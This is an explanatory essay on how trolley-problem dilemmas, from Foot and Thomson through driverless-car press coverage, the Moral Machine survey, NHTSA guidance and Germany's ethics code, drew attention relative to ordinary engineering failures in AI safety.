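# How hypothetical dilemmas shaped public and regulatory attention in AI safety

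## Thought experiments, ordinary engineering failures and competition for attention

A hypothetical dilemma is an invented situation, usually with lives at stake, that forces a choice between a few stated options. Philosophers use them to examine moral principles. Since about 2012, journalists, campaigners and governments have also used them to discuss the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In one, a driverless car with failed brakes must harm either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. In another, a user asks a chatbot whether it would insult somebody to prevent a nuclear war. Films about swarms of assassin drones offer no such choice, but they belong to the same history because they also put an invented scene at the centre of a policy debate.

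In the same years, AI systems harmed people through ordinary engineering failures, meaning misperception, bad data, poor interfaces, misconfiguration or weak organisational safety practice. Critics of the dilemmas argue that they received attention, rules or money that would otherwise have gone to these failures. The complaint may be right, but it is easy to make without proof, since a famous dilemma and a neglected defect can appear in the same year and be unrelated.

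### The trolley problem and what it was for

Most of these scenarios are modelled on the trolley problem, which began as a brief analogy in an article about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Foot (1967) examined a principle from Catholic ethics that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to intend that harm. She compared two cases. In one, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. In both cases, one death would save five people, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea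 of the judge framing an innocent man.

Under the Catholic principle, the cases differ because the judge aims at a death and the driver only foresees one. Foot preferred an account in which people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to aid them, with the negative duties generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others, which is much harder to justify.

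Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the puzzle in a 1976 paper that disputed Foot's answer. The lecture notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote her counterexample. Frank is a passenger on a trolley whose driver has just died of shock. If Frank does nothing, he kills nobody and merely lets five people die. By Foot's reasoning he should leave the trolley alone, but Thomson assumed that anyone who would allow the driver to turn the trolley would also allow Frank to. The same paper includes a nuclear version of the dilemma, in which a president can deflect a bomb from New York onto the smaller city of Worcester.

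In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced Frank with a bystander beside a switch, and compared the bystander with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. She asked why the bystander may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate. It is at best too simple to answer that the surgeon uses the young man. The surgeon does need the young man to save the five patients, whereas the bystander could save the five people on the main line even if the man on the side track vanished. But Thomson then changed the case so that the side track rejoined the main line, with only the one man's body to stop the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now needs him just as the surgeon needs the young man, and Thomson still thought turning the trolley was permissible.

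This is close to the method of a controlled experiment. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes it as changing the starting conditions of a moral situation until people's intuitions change, and then asking which feature made the difference. This works only if everything else stays fixed, so the scenarios include detailed stipulations that rule out ways a reader might otherwise avoid the dilemma. In Thomson's version, the brakes have failed, the valley sides are too steep to climb, the surgeon's transplants always take and the young man has the right blood type. Kamm (2024), a philosopher in the same tradition, stipulates that the one person is equal to each of the five in every morally relevant respect.

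One of these stipulations is that outcomes are certain. Foot wrote that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold in the side of the tunnel and cling on. If he did, the driver would not leap off and kill him with a crowbar, whereas the judge needs his victim dead. Foot thought this difference very important in an uncertain world. She put it aside partly because medicine does sometimes offer near-certainties, and partly because she wanted to know whether intention matters even when the odds are the same. Thomson similarly acknowledged that the bystander runs a moral risk, because the five "workmen" might, for all he knows, be gangsters who have tied the sixth man to the track.

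In *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection that shares Thomson's title, Lillehammer points out that academic philosophers usually locate the problem in the comparison between two cases. The popular version drops the second case and asks only what you would do. This changes the exercise substantially, because a single dilemma can't isolate which difference between cases matters. Lillehammer also records that Thomson later changed her mind and concluded that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley, which suggests that the puzzle is a poor way to settle what someone should do.

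*Thought experiment 10* (Edmonds, 2025) describes how the trolley problem nevertheless grew from an academic puzzle into a "runaway meme". *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts how the press took up its application to driverless cars around 2015. In 2012 the legal scholar Barbara Fried complained of the problem's "intellectual hegemony" in moral philosophy. She objected to the whole style of argument, in which a few people choose among a few actions whose results everyone knows in advance. Some philosophers think the style can also handle uncertainty. In the collection that Lillehammer edited, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless treat imposing a risk as itself a kind of harm, which lets them extend the doctrine of double effect, Foot's old target, to cases involving probabilities.

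### How a safety engineer would read the same story

Before reaching the dilemma in Thomson's story, a railway engineer would ask why the brakes failed, why there was no second set, and who let six men work on a live track in a steep valley without a lookout.

One of Thomson's variants of the transplant case describes an ordinary hospital accident. The five patients need organs because of the surgeon's own mistake. Some assistants were out sick, so the surgeon took over their work of dispensing drugs, and one day, tired and careless, he gave five people a chemical that destroyed their organs. Thomson adds this to test whether the surgeon may operate if he will otherwise have killed the five, and she thinks he plainly may not. A hospital safety officer would focus entirely on the staffing and the dispensing, and would see the transplant question as a distraction.

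Safety engineering starts from hazards, conditions that could lead to harm. Engineers estimate how often each hazard will arise and how bad the result would be, then examine the safeguards against it. Much of this work involves rates, such as failures per million hours of operation. No safeguard is perfect, so engineers put several in a row. If three independent checks each miss one error in a hundred, only one error in a million gets past all of them (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). This calculation is valid only if the checks are independent. The psychologist James Reason pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes that sometimes line up, and in real organisations the same pressure often opens holes in several slices at once.

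An ordinary engineering failure could involve a hospital pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein. A nurse types 5.0, but the decimal key sticks and the pump delivers 50. The software has a dose limit, but the ward switched it off months ago because it kept setting off false alarms. A second nurse checks the setting at the end of a long shift and misreads it as the 5.0 she expects, and the patient stops breathing.

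That is an ordinary engineering failure. Nobody chose between one life and another, and the useful decisions came months earlier, when somebody could have replaced a keypad or fixed a false alarm. A hypothetical dilemma begins after all of this has gone wrong. It can still raise a real question, since designers may have to decide in advance how a machine should behave once every safeguard has failed, but it contains no information about how often that will happen.

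### Why vivid cases draw attention

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is much easier to think of words that begin with a given letter than words that have it in third place.

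People make the same kind of error about deadly risks. *Availability*, an essay in the online collection on reasoning Read the Sequences, summarises a 1978 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. Their subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders than suicides, though the errors alone do not establish this.

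In the last pages of their 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman speculated, without an experiment, about the effects of invented events. They suggested that a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war temporarily makes such a war seem more likely to viewers. They also suggested that one compelling scenario may inhibit others, particularly those with different endings. If so, this would be a psychological mechanism for displacement.

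Availability can also make people worry too little. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. People who judge by what they can remember will underrate any disaster that has not happened yet, and a vivid imagined scenario might be one of the few things that corrects them. This applies to catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, because there is no past case to remember.

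The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a related effect, probability neglect, that depends more on feeling than on memory. When an outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was the loss of $20, the figures were $1 and $18. The shock was frightening enough that its odds barely affected what people would pay. A dilemma about a dying child, which gives no odds at all, plausibly affects readers in a similar way.

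Adding detail to a scenario can also make it seem more likely, even though the probability of two events both happening can never exceed the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people regularly break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They asked 245 students about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the geometric mean of their answers was 2.2%. For others, who estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, it was 3.1%, although the first description already includes every such flood. Experts at a forecasting congress made the same error. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, while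 another put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break at 0.47%.

People make this error because of the causal link between the details. In another problem, 58% of respondents thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman instead paired one man's age with a different man's heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

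Suppose a story has five steps, and each is 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 49%. For the first three it is 34%, and for all five it is about 17% (0.7 to the fifth power). Each added step makes the whole story less likely, but the story may well feel more convincing if that step also explains what comes next.

Now suppose a device can fail in ten unrelated ways, each with a 5% chance of occurring during its life. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 40%. That is more than twice the probability of the five-step story, though none of the ten failures makes much of a story by itself. Ordinary engineering failures tend to follow this pattern. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable failure that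 can happen in many unlikely ways.

Scenarios can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. Dilemmas also differ from forecasts. The trolley problem asks what someone should do, and a reader can think hard about it while believing that it will never happen. The experiments are relevant to dilemmas only to the extent that people move from asking "what should the car do?" to assuming "this is what the danger looks like". None of the experiments measured what people stopped paying attention to as a result.

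### A test for displacement

News coverage is a link between what individual readers think about and what governments prioritize. Agenda-setting is the influence of that coverage on which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. In the classic 1972 study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the issues undecided voters in one North Carolina town ranked highest closely matched those that had received the most coverage. This was a correlation, so it did not establish how much the coverage had influenced the voters.

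A claim of displacement needs the same caution about cause. It holds only if all of these conditions do:

1. The dilemma was prominent in the press, in policy or in funding.
2. People knew of a specific engineering failure at the time, or could have known of it, and it got less attention.
3. There is reason to think that the dilemma's prominence caused the neglect.

Prominence is the easiest requirement to establish, by counting articles or reading the text of a rule. The requirement that people could have known of the failure at the time guards against hindsight, because nothing could have drawn attention away from a defect that nobody could have found until years later. If a company kept its near misses secret, that alone may explain why the press did not cover them, even if no dilemma was competing for attention.

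Most claims that hypothetical dilemmas drew attention away from ordinary failures are likely to be weakest on causation. The launch of a new technology can lead to both philosophical puzzles and crashes. A dilemma can also enlarge the audience for a subject, including by attracting reporters who go on to cover the crashes. Faults such as sticking keys and disabled alarms rarely made headlines even before anyone worried about AI, so their obscurity afterwards is weak evidence that dilemmas displaced them.

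The most persuasive evidence that dilemmas draw attention away from engineering failures would come from settings where attention or money is limited. A committee that spends four of its six meetings on a dilemma has two left for everything else, and its minutes may show which items it dropped. Grant budgets impose similar limits. Newspapers and their websites can expand their coverage more easily, so the evidence there has to come from timing, the testimony of editors and officials, or experiments that show some people a dramatic scenario and then compare their concern about other harms with that of people who never saw it. Without such evidence, the fact that a dilemma was famous while a defect was neglected does not show that one caused the other.

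## 2012 to 2018: The trolley problem becomes the public question about driverless cars

By early 2012, people close to Google's self-driving car project had reportedly begun to describe its cars as if they could not fail. One said that the car "always does the right thing". Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford, disagreed on technical and moral grounds. In *Driving at Perfection* (Smith, 2012), he pointed out that all systems fail, and that Google had not driven far enough to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. He estimated that Americans crashed about once every 160,000 miles. A car with that crash rate would have only about a 1% chance of covering 725,000 miles without a crash, so Google's cars would have to drive at least that far, on representative roads, with no crashes and no human help, before anyone could be 99% confident that they crashed less often. To show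 the same for fatal crashes, they would have to drive 300 million miles. The cars had reportedly covered some 200,000 miles with occasional human intervention, and 1,000 without any.

To explain his moral objection, Smith asked readers to imagine driving between two big trucks on a narrow mountain road when the brakes fail on the truck behind. If you stay in your lane, the trucks will crush you. If you veer right, you go off a cliff, and if you veer left, you hit a motorcyclist. Smith gave no answer. He wanted to show that there isn't always a single right choice and that engineers should not presume to know what it is.

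That November, the psychologist Gary Marcus posed another dilemma in a *New Yorker* essay, quoted in FlowingData's *Machines and built-in morality* (2012). In his scenario, the reader's car is crossing a bridge at fifty miles per hour when a school bus carrying forty children gets in its way, and the car must risk either the reader's life or the children's. John Pavlus replied in *MIT Technology Review* that the real problems would be "practical issues of product and interface design", a passage quoted in Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction*.

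Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, made the link to Foot and Thomson explicit. He wrote an op-ed for *Wired* in July 2013, *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, and then a longer article for *The Atlantic*, *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. Lin argued that we may forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second, but that programmers have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility. He answered the objection that such cases would almost never happen by saying that programmers must still tell the car what to do in every situation they can foresee. Much of the *Atlantic* article covers more ordinary problems, such as a car that stops dead for a small branch because it won't cross a double yellow line, and is hit by the human drivers behind it. Lin also discusses hacking, insurance, and drivers who cut in front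 of a driverless car because they know it will give way.

By January 2015, Smith thought the trolley problem was getting too much attention. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (Smith, 2015), he recalled that in late 2014 journalists, regulators and academics had asked him "who to kill" more than any other question. An influential working group he belonged to had even briefly identified the trolley problem as one of the most significant barriers to full automation. He would have preferred them to ask how safe a car must be before it goes on sale, given that human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. This is some of the better evidence from these years that the trolley problem displaced other questions, but it is one participant's recollection, and Smith does not name anything that the group neglected as a result.

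Headline writers put the question more bluntly. In June 2015, Techdirt published *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You*, which opened with Google's record of thirteen accidents in about a million autonomous miles, none of them Google's fault by its own account. On 22 October, MIT Technology Review published *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill*, which described a trap. If people refuse to buy cars that would sacrifice their owners, more people will die in ordinary cars, which crash more often. The idea came from a draft paper by three psychologists and computer scientists.

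### Approving of a car and wanting to buy it

Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan first met in person inside a driverless car in Abu Dhabi in November 2012, according to Lester, in *A study on driverless-car ethics offers a troubling look into our values*. With Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics, they ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, and *Science* published the results in June 2016. They recruited 1,928 Americans across the six surveys through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*).

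| Survey | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 76% said yes (95% confidence interval 69 to 82) |
| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice, with 1 to 100 pedestrians at stake | 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, imagining a relative on board | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
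| 4 | 267 | How to divide 100 points among several algorithms | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce the sacrifice | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a law | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without |

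People thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save more lives, and they were happy for others to own such a car, but they wanted one that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everybody is tempted to free-ride on everybody else's good behaviour. Regulation is the usual remedy, but here it might backfire, because if a law discouraged people from buying driverless cars, slower adoption could cause more deaths than the better algorithm prevented.

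The moral judgment held up across the surveys. Even when people imagined a relative in the car, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. The prediction about sales has weaker support. In 2015 nobody could buy such a car, and the people who rated their interest at 21 had just imagined the car killing them, in some cases along with their own child. An actual buyer might never think about that possibility. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that their result reflected opinion at the start of a new issue and might not last. They also expected the emotional force of these cases to give them "a disproportionate weight in individual and public decisions", however rare the cases were.

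### October 2016

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to give a direct answer to the trolley problem, and it regretted doing so within days. At the 2016 Paris motor show, the journalist Michael Taylor interviewed Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance and active safety. *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016), published on 5 October, quotes him as saying, "Save the one in the car." Von Hugo reasoned that if a car were sacrificed to save others, what happened to them afterwards would still be uncertain, "so you save the ones you know you can save". This reasoning doesn't apply in the trolley problem, which stipulates that everyone's fate is certain.

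Taylor's report also ran in *Car and Driver*, and other outlets picked it up. On 13 October the Boston public broadcaster WGBH used it in *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016) to illustrate one of the biggest questions about self-driving cars. Two days later, Morris (2016) covered it for *Fortune* in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*. Brown's article for *Inverse* was headlined "Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers".

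Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, then said that the press had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. In a statement printed in full in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. Taylor's Australian article quotes von Hugo at greater length. The extra words explain his position without reversing it, but they come from the same reporter and so don't independently confirm what he said. Jalopnik observed that either answer would look bad for Mercedes, since its cars would be running down pedestrians to protect rich occupants or killing the company's own customers.

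President Barack Obama took up the subject the same month, in a conversation with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, that *Wired* published on 12 October, as MIT News reported. Obama said that driverless cars could drastically reduce traffic deaths, and then described a car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its occupant. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quotes him: "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" Rahwan worked in Ito's lab, and his team had put a website of such dilemmas online that June. The team later cited the interview as support for seeking public consensus. The interview shows how far the dilemma had spread, but it is not independent of the people promoting it.

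In *Yikes - even Barack Obama wants to solve robocar "Trolley Problems" now*, Brad Templeton, who wrote and lectured about driverless cars, complained that he almost never gave a talk without somebody asking about the trolley problem. At another speaker's talk it was the second question, and the speaker looked at his watch and said he had won a bet with himself. Templeton also compared the lives that solving such dilemmas might save with the lives lost to delay. Suppose that driverless cars would halve the 30,000 or so road deaths in the United States each year, and that one true dilemma occurs for every 1,000 of the remaining deaths. That makes 15 dilemmas a year. If a better choice saved one life each time, it would save 300 lives over twenty years, roughly the number that would be lost by introducing the cars a week later. Templeton was guessing at the rate of dilemmas, and he called for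 research to measure it. His argument also assumes that work on dilemmas would delay the cars, which need not be true if a few people can do it while others work on basics such as the brakes.

By January 2017 the dilemma had reached prime-time television, in an episode of the CBS legal drama *Bull* about whether an experimental car should be allowed to kill its own passenger (Ethics Alarms, *Self Driving Car Ethics*, 2017).

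### What the engineers were working on

In December 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, called the trolley problem "a fun problem for philosophers". According to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, he said the cars could not weigh one person's worth against another's, such as a nun's against a convict's. Engineers had designed them to try hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then things that don't move. This is a kind of moral ranking, but it only requires the car to distinguish three broad categories.

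In August 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's sister company X, said the team had not encountered anything close to a trolley problem in millions of miles of driving. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) summed up the engineers' view in its title. Chatham said the answer was nearly always to brake. Smith had proposed a similar approach in 2015, using simple weighted rules such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane.

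Braking has the advantage that the car only needs to detect early that somebody is in front of it, not who they are. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres, so if it brakes at once, it will not hit a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. If the software needs another half-second to recognise the pedestrian, the car travels nearly 7 metres before it starts to slow, and hits the pedestrian at about 18 miles per hour.

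Developers spent these years on such problems. In *Automated Driving*, a 2012 presentation to the Transportation Research Board, Mercedes reported that its prototype stereo camera took about 0.2 seconds to detect a potential collision. Smith noted in 2015 that emergency braking systems already on the market sometimes detected objects that weren't there and missed real ones. Templeton added that counting pedestrians was very difficult with low-resolution lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and that counting the people inside another car was even harder. Many of the popular dilemmas assumed that a car could do both.

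Handing control between car and driver was another worry. Von Hugo told Taylor in Paris that Mercedes had put more than 1,000 people through a driving simulator, partly to see whether they understood how to switch the automation on and off and whether they suffered "mode confusion" about what the car was doing. These tests appear near the end of an article headlined "Save the driver, says Benz". Von Hugo also said that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing dilemmas from arising. If that is even roughly right, few engineers were working on the dilemma that dominated the headlines.

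Google's test data still fell short of the evidence of safety that Smith had asked for in 2012. In Robohub's *The practical path to driverless cars* (2014), he remarked that the data came from specially trained drivers, mostly in their 20s and 30s, around San Francisco, where it doesn't snow. By December 2015 the test cars had driven more than 2.2 million miles, 58% of them in autonomous mode, and had been in 17 crashes. The autonomous total of about 1.3 million miles was well past Smith's 725,000, but he had required those miles to be on representative roads and without incident. The total was also far below the 300 million miles he had given for fatal crashes.

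### The Moral Machine

Rahwan's team had launched its website, the Moral Machine, on 23 June 2016. It showed visitors two pictures of a car in an unavoidable accident, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?" If the car stayed on course, one group of one to five characters died, and if it swerved, another group did. Braking was not an option. In the team's published example, the brakes have just failed. Templeton said this should practically never happen to a car with two redundant braking systems.

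Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians crossing legally or jaywalking
- passengers or pedestrians
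- staying on course or swerving

Each session presented a visitor with thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve focused on the first six factors in the list, with two dilemmas for each. In those twelve, the software also randomised the last three factors, so that elderly characters, for instance, were as likely as young ones to be jaywalking. This allowed the team to estimate each factor's average marginal component effect, which is the difference between the probability of sparing characters with an attribute and the probability of sparing those with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied. The effect for youth was 0.49. Since one group lives and the other dies, this means people spared the young about three times in four.

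People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless, though less strongly. The choice between passengers and pedestrians, which had caused trouble for Mercedes, produced the second smallest of the nine effects.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their nine scores. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets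 and a marked preference for women. Respondents in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). People in more unequal countries distinguished more between high-status and low-status characters.

The coverage was again enormous, and PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* (2018) appeared on the day the results came out. Awad and colleagues were more careful about how governments should use the results. They called the three strongest preferences building blocks for discussion, even if policymakers rejected them, and said officials should know what the public wants without being bound by it. In their view, a government that gave children no special protection would have to explain why and prepare for a backlash the first time a car sacrificed one. But policymakers should not treat the data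 as "the final word on societal preferences", because visitors were self-selected and mostly male, college-educated and in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues also conceded that it was technologically unrealistic for a car to know for certain who everyone was and who would die.

Awad and colleagues said only that it was extremely hard to estimate how often real cars would face such choices, and that the right rule did not depend on it. That may be true of the rule's content, but how much of a regulator's time the rule deserves depends mostly on how often it would apply. By 2018 regulators had already begun to spend time on it. In 2017 a German government commission had proposed that cars should never choose between people by age, which ruled out one of the three preferences that the Moral Machine's visitors held most strongly.

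## 2016 to 2021: Regulators write crash dilemmas into policy, and some take them out

The crash dilemma entered US federal policy in September 2016, three months after the Moral Machine went online. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the design of American vehicles, wanted companies to send it a safety assessment letter before they tested or deployed automated vehicles on public roads. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) listed 15 areas for the letter to cover, including "Ethical Considerations".

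NHTSA started from three aims that most drivers share: safety, mobility and legality. Usually a vehicle can meet all three, but sometimes they conflict. In NHTSA's main example, a double-parked car blocks one lane of a two-lane road. The automated vehicle behind it can either wait or cross a double yellow line, which most states forbid, and risk meeting an oncoming car. Patrick Lin had discussed much the same problem in *The Atlantic*.

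NHTSA turned to something like the trolley problem only after that, in a three-sentence paragraph. It noted that protecting one person may sometimes endanger another, and that the programming will then have a large influence on who gets hurt. It asked companies to develop their algorithms for resolving such conflicts "transparently", with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users, but did not say whom a vehicle should protect. In a note at the back, the agency explained that it meant only to raise the topic.

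The most practical point in NHTSA's ethics text is its warning that software may contain an implicit ethical rule even if its programmers never intended one. For example, a car that always keeps to the middle of its lane passes closer to cyclists than one that moves over for them, so its programmers have put cyclists at some extra risk without deciding to.

### One page in 112

The ethics text fills about one page of a 112-page document. The next four or so cover the conditions a system is designed for, how it detects and responds to hazards, what it does when something fails, and how its makers test all this. NHTSA listed 28 ordinary driving skills there, including merging at high speed, yielding to pedestrians and obeying construction workers who direct traffic. It expected a faulty vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping outside the flow of traffic, and it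 told designers to allow for human drivers who are drunk, drowsy or not paying attention.

NHTSA's treatment of driver-assistance systems does look like the kind of misplaced priority that critics complained about. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, and from Level 3 upwards the system does the watching. NHTSA applied the ethics item to Level 2 systems but exempted them from the items on operating conditions, fallback and hazard detection, so on paper a company did not have to report whether its system could detect a stopped truck.

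This makes some sense, because at Level 2 the driver is supposed to detect the truck. NHTSA also devoted about two pages to the lower levels of automation. It urged companies to put "significant emphasis" on the risk that drivers would trust the automation too much and stop supervising it. It suggested that a car could monitor its driver and bring itself to a safe state if the driver stopped paying attention. It also wanted companies to limit the use of these systems in conditions they were not designed for. NHTSA gave this detailed advice about an ordinary engineering failure in the same document as the dilemma.

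For each area, a company would tick one of three boxes (meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable), and a named official would sign beside the tick. For the ethics item, the company would presumably have had to explain which rules it had chosen and whom it had consulted, since NHTSA offered no test that an algorithm could pass or fail. Nobody found out what would have satisfied the agency. The letter was voluntary, and according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Secretary Chao Revamps Federal Policies for Automated Vehicles (Pt. 1)* (2017), no manufacturer sent one in over the following year.

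### Ethics comes out

On 12 September 2017, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which has 12 areas instead of 15. According to *First Take*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the three missing areas are privacy, registration and certification, and ethical considerations.

NHTSA gave no direct reason for dropping ethics. It wrote that the 12 remaining areas reflected an industry consensus on the most important aspects of design, and acknowledged in an endnote that companies should still consider ethics and privacy. Eno reported that NHTSA removed both because its expectations were unclear, and quoted an agency official who said more research was needed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group that had asked for changes to the 2016 policy, gave another explanation in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal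 Automated Driving System Guidance*, writing that there is no consensus on an ethical framework for these vehicles. This is a supporter's account of the decision, but it fits with the other two explanations, since a regulator can hardly explain what it expects without an agreed standard.

When NHTSA removed the dilemma, it also reduced the engineering guidance, which suggests that the dilemma had not been taking space from engineering. The new document had only 27 pages by CEI's count. NHTSA kept the headings on operating conditions, detection, fallback and testing, but left out the list of 28 skills and only cited the Californian research behind it. It also restricted the guidance to Level 3 and above, which removed the advice about inattentive drivers in Level 2 cars. It kept the double yellow line example under the heading of traffic law, and still expected vehicles to get past a broken-down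 car safely.

Companies now had even less to do. They could publish a self-assessment stating, for each area, that they had considered it or that it did not apply. NHTSA could not compel them to publish one and did not approve the ones they published. The agency called this a "nonregulatory approach" and said it did not want to impede innovation. That reluctance to regulate explains the thin engineering guidance much better than competition from the trolley problem does, since the guidance no longer included the trolley problem.

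### The German code

Alexander Dobrindt, Germany's transport minister, appointed a 14-member commission to consider the subject. It first met on 30 September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the national motoring club, Volkswagen's head of research and Daimler's board member for legal affairs. That autumn, Daimler disowned Christoph von Hugo's remarks about saving the people in the car.

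The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules the following June, in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Four of them deal directly with dilemmas:

- Rule 5 tells designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, through better sensors and brakes, for example, or by keeping vehicles to roads they can handle.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
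- Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a "genuine" dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, or program a car to resolve it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

The reasoning behind Rule 8 comes from criminal law. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court judges culpability after the crash, when it knows the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to decide what the car will do years before. The commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgments into general rules.

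Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission explained this apparent conflict by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. Suppose crashes kill 10 of a town's 100,000 residents each year, at random, and new software reduces this to 6. Everyone's risk falls from 10 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000, so even the six who will die had reason to agree to the software beforehand.

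The commission recognised that the argument works only if everyone's risk falls equally. If all six victims came from the town's 5,000 cyclists, a cyclist's risk would rise twelvefold, to 120 in 100,000, so cyclists would have good reason to object.

The commission declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, following a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court rejected a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. But its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved, and they asked for further studies. They also conceded that no vehicle could yet predict the results of a crash as reliably as the textbook cases assume.

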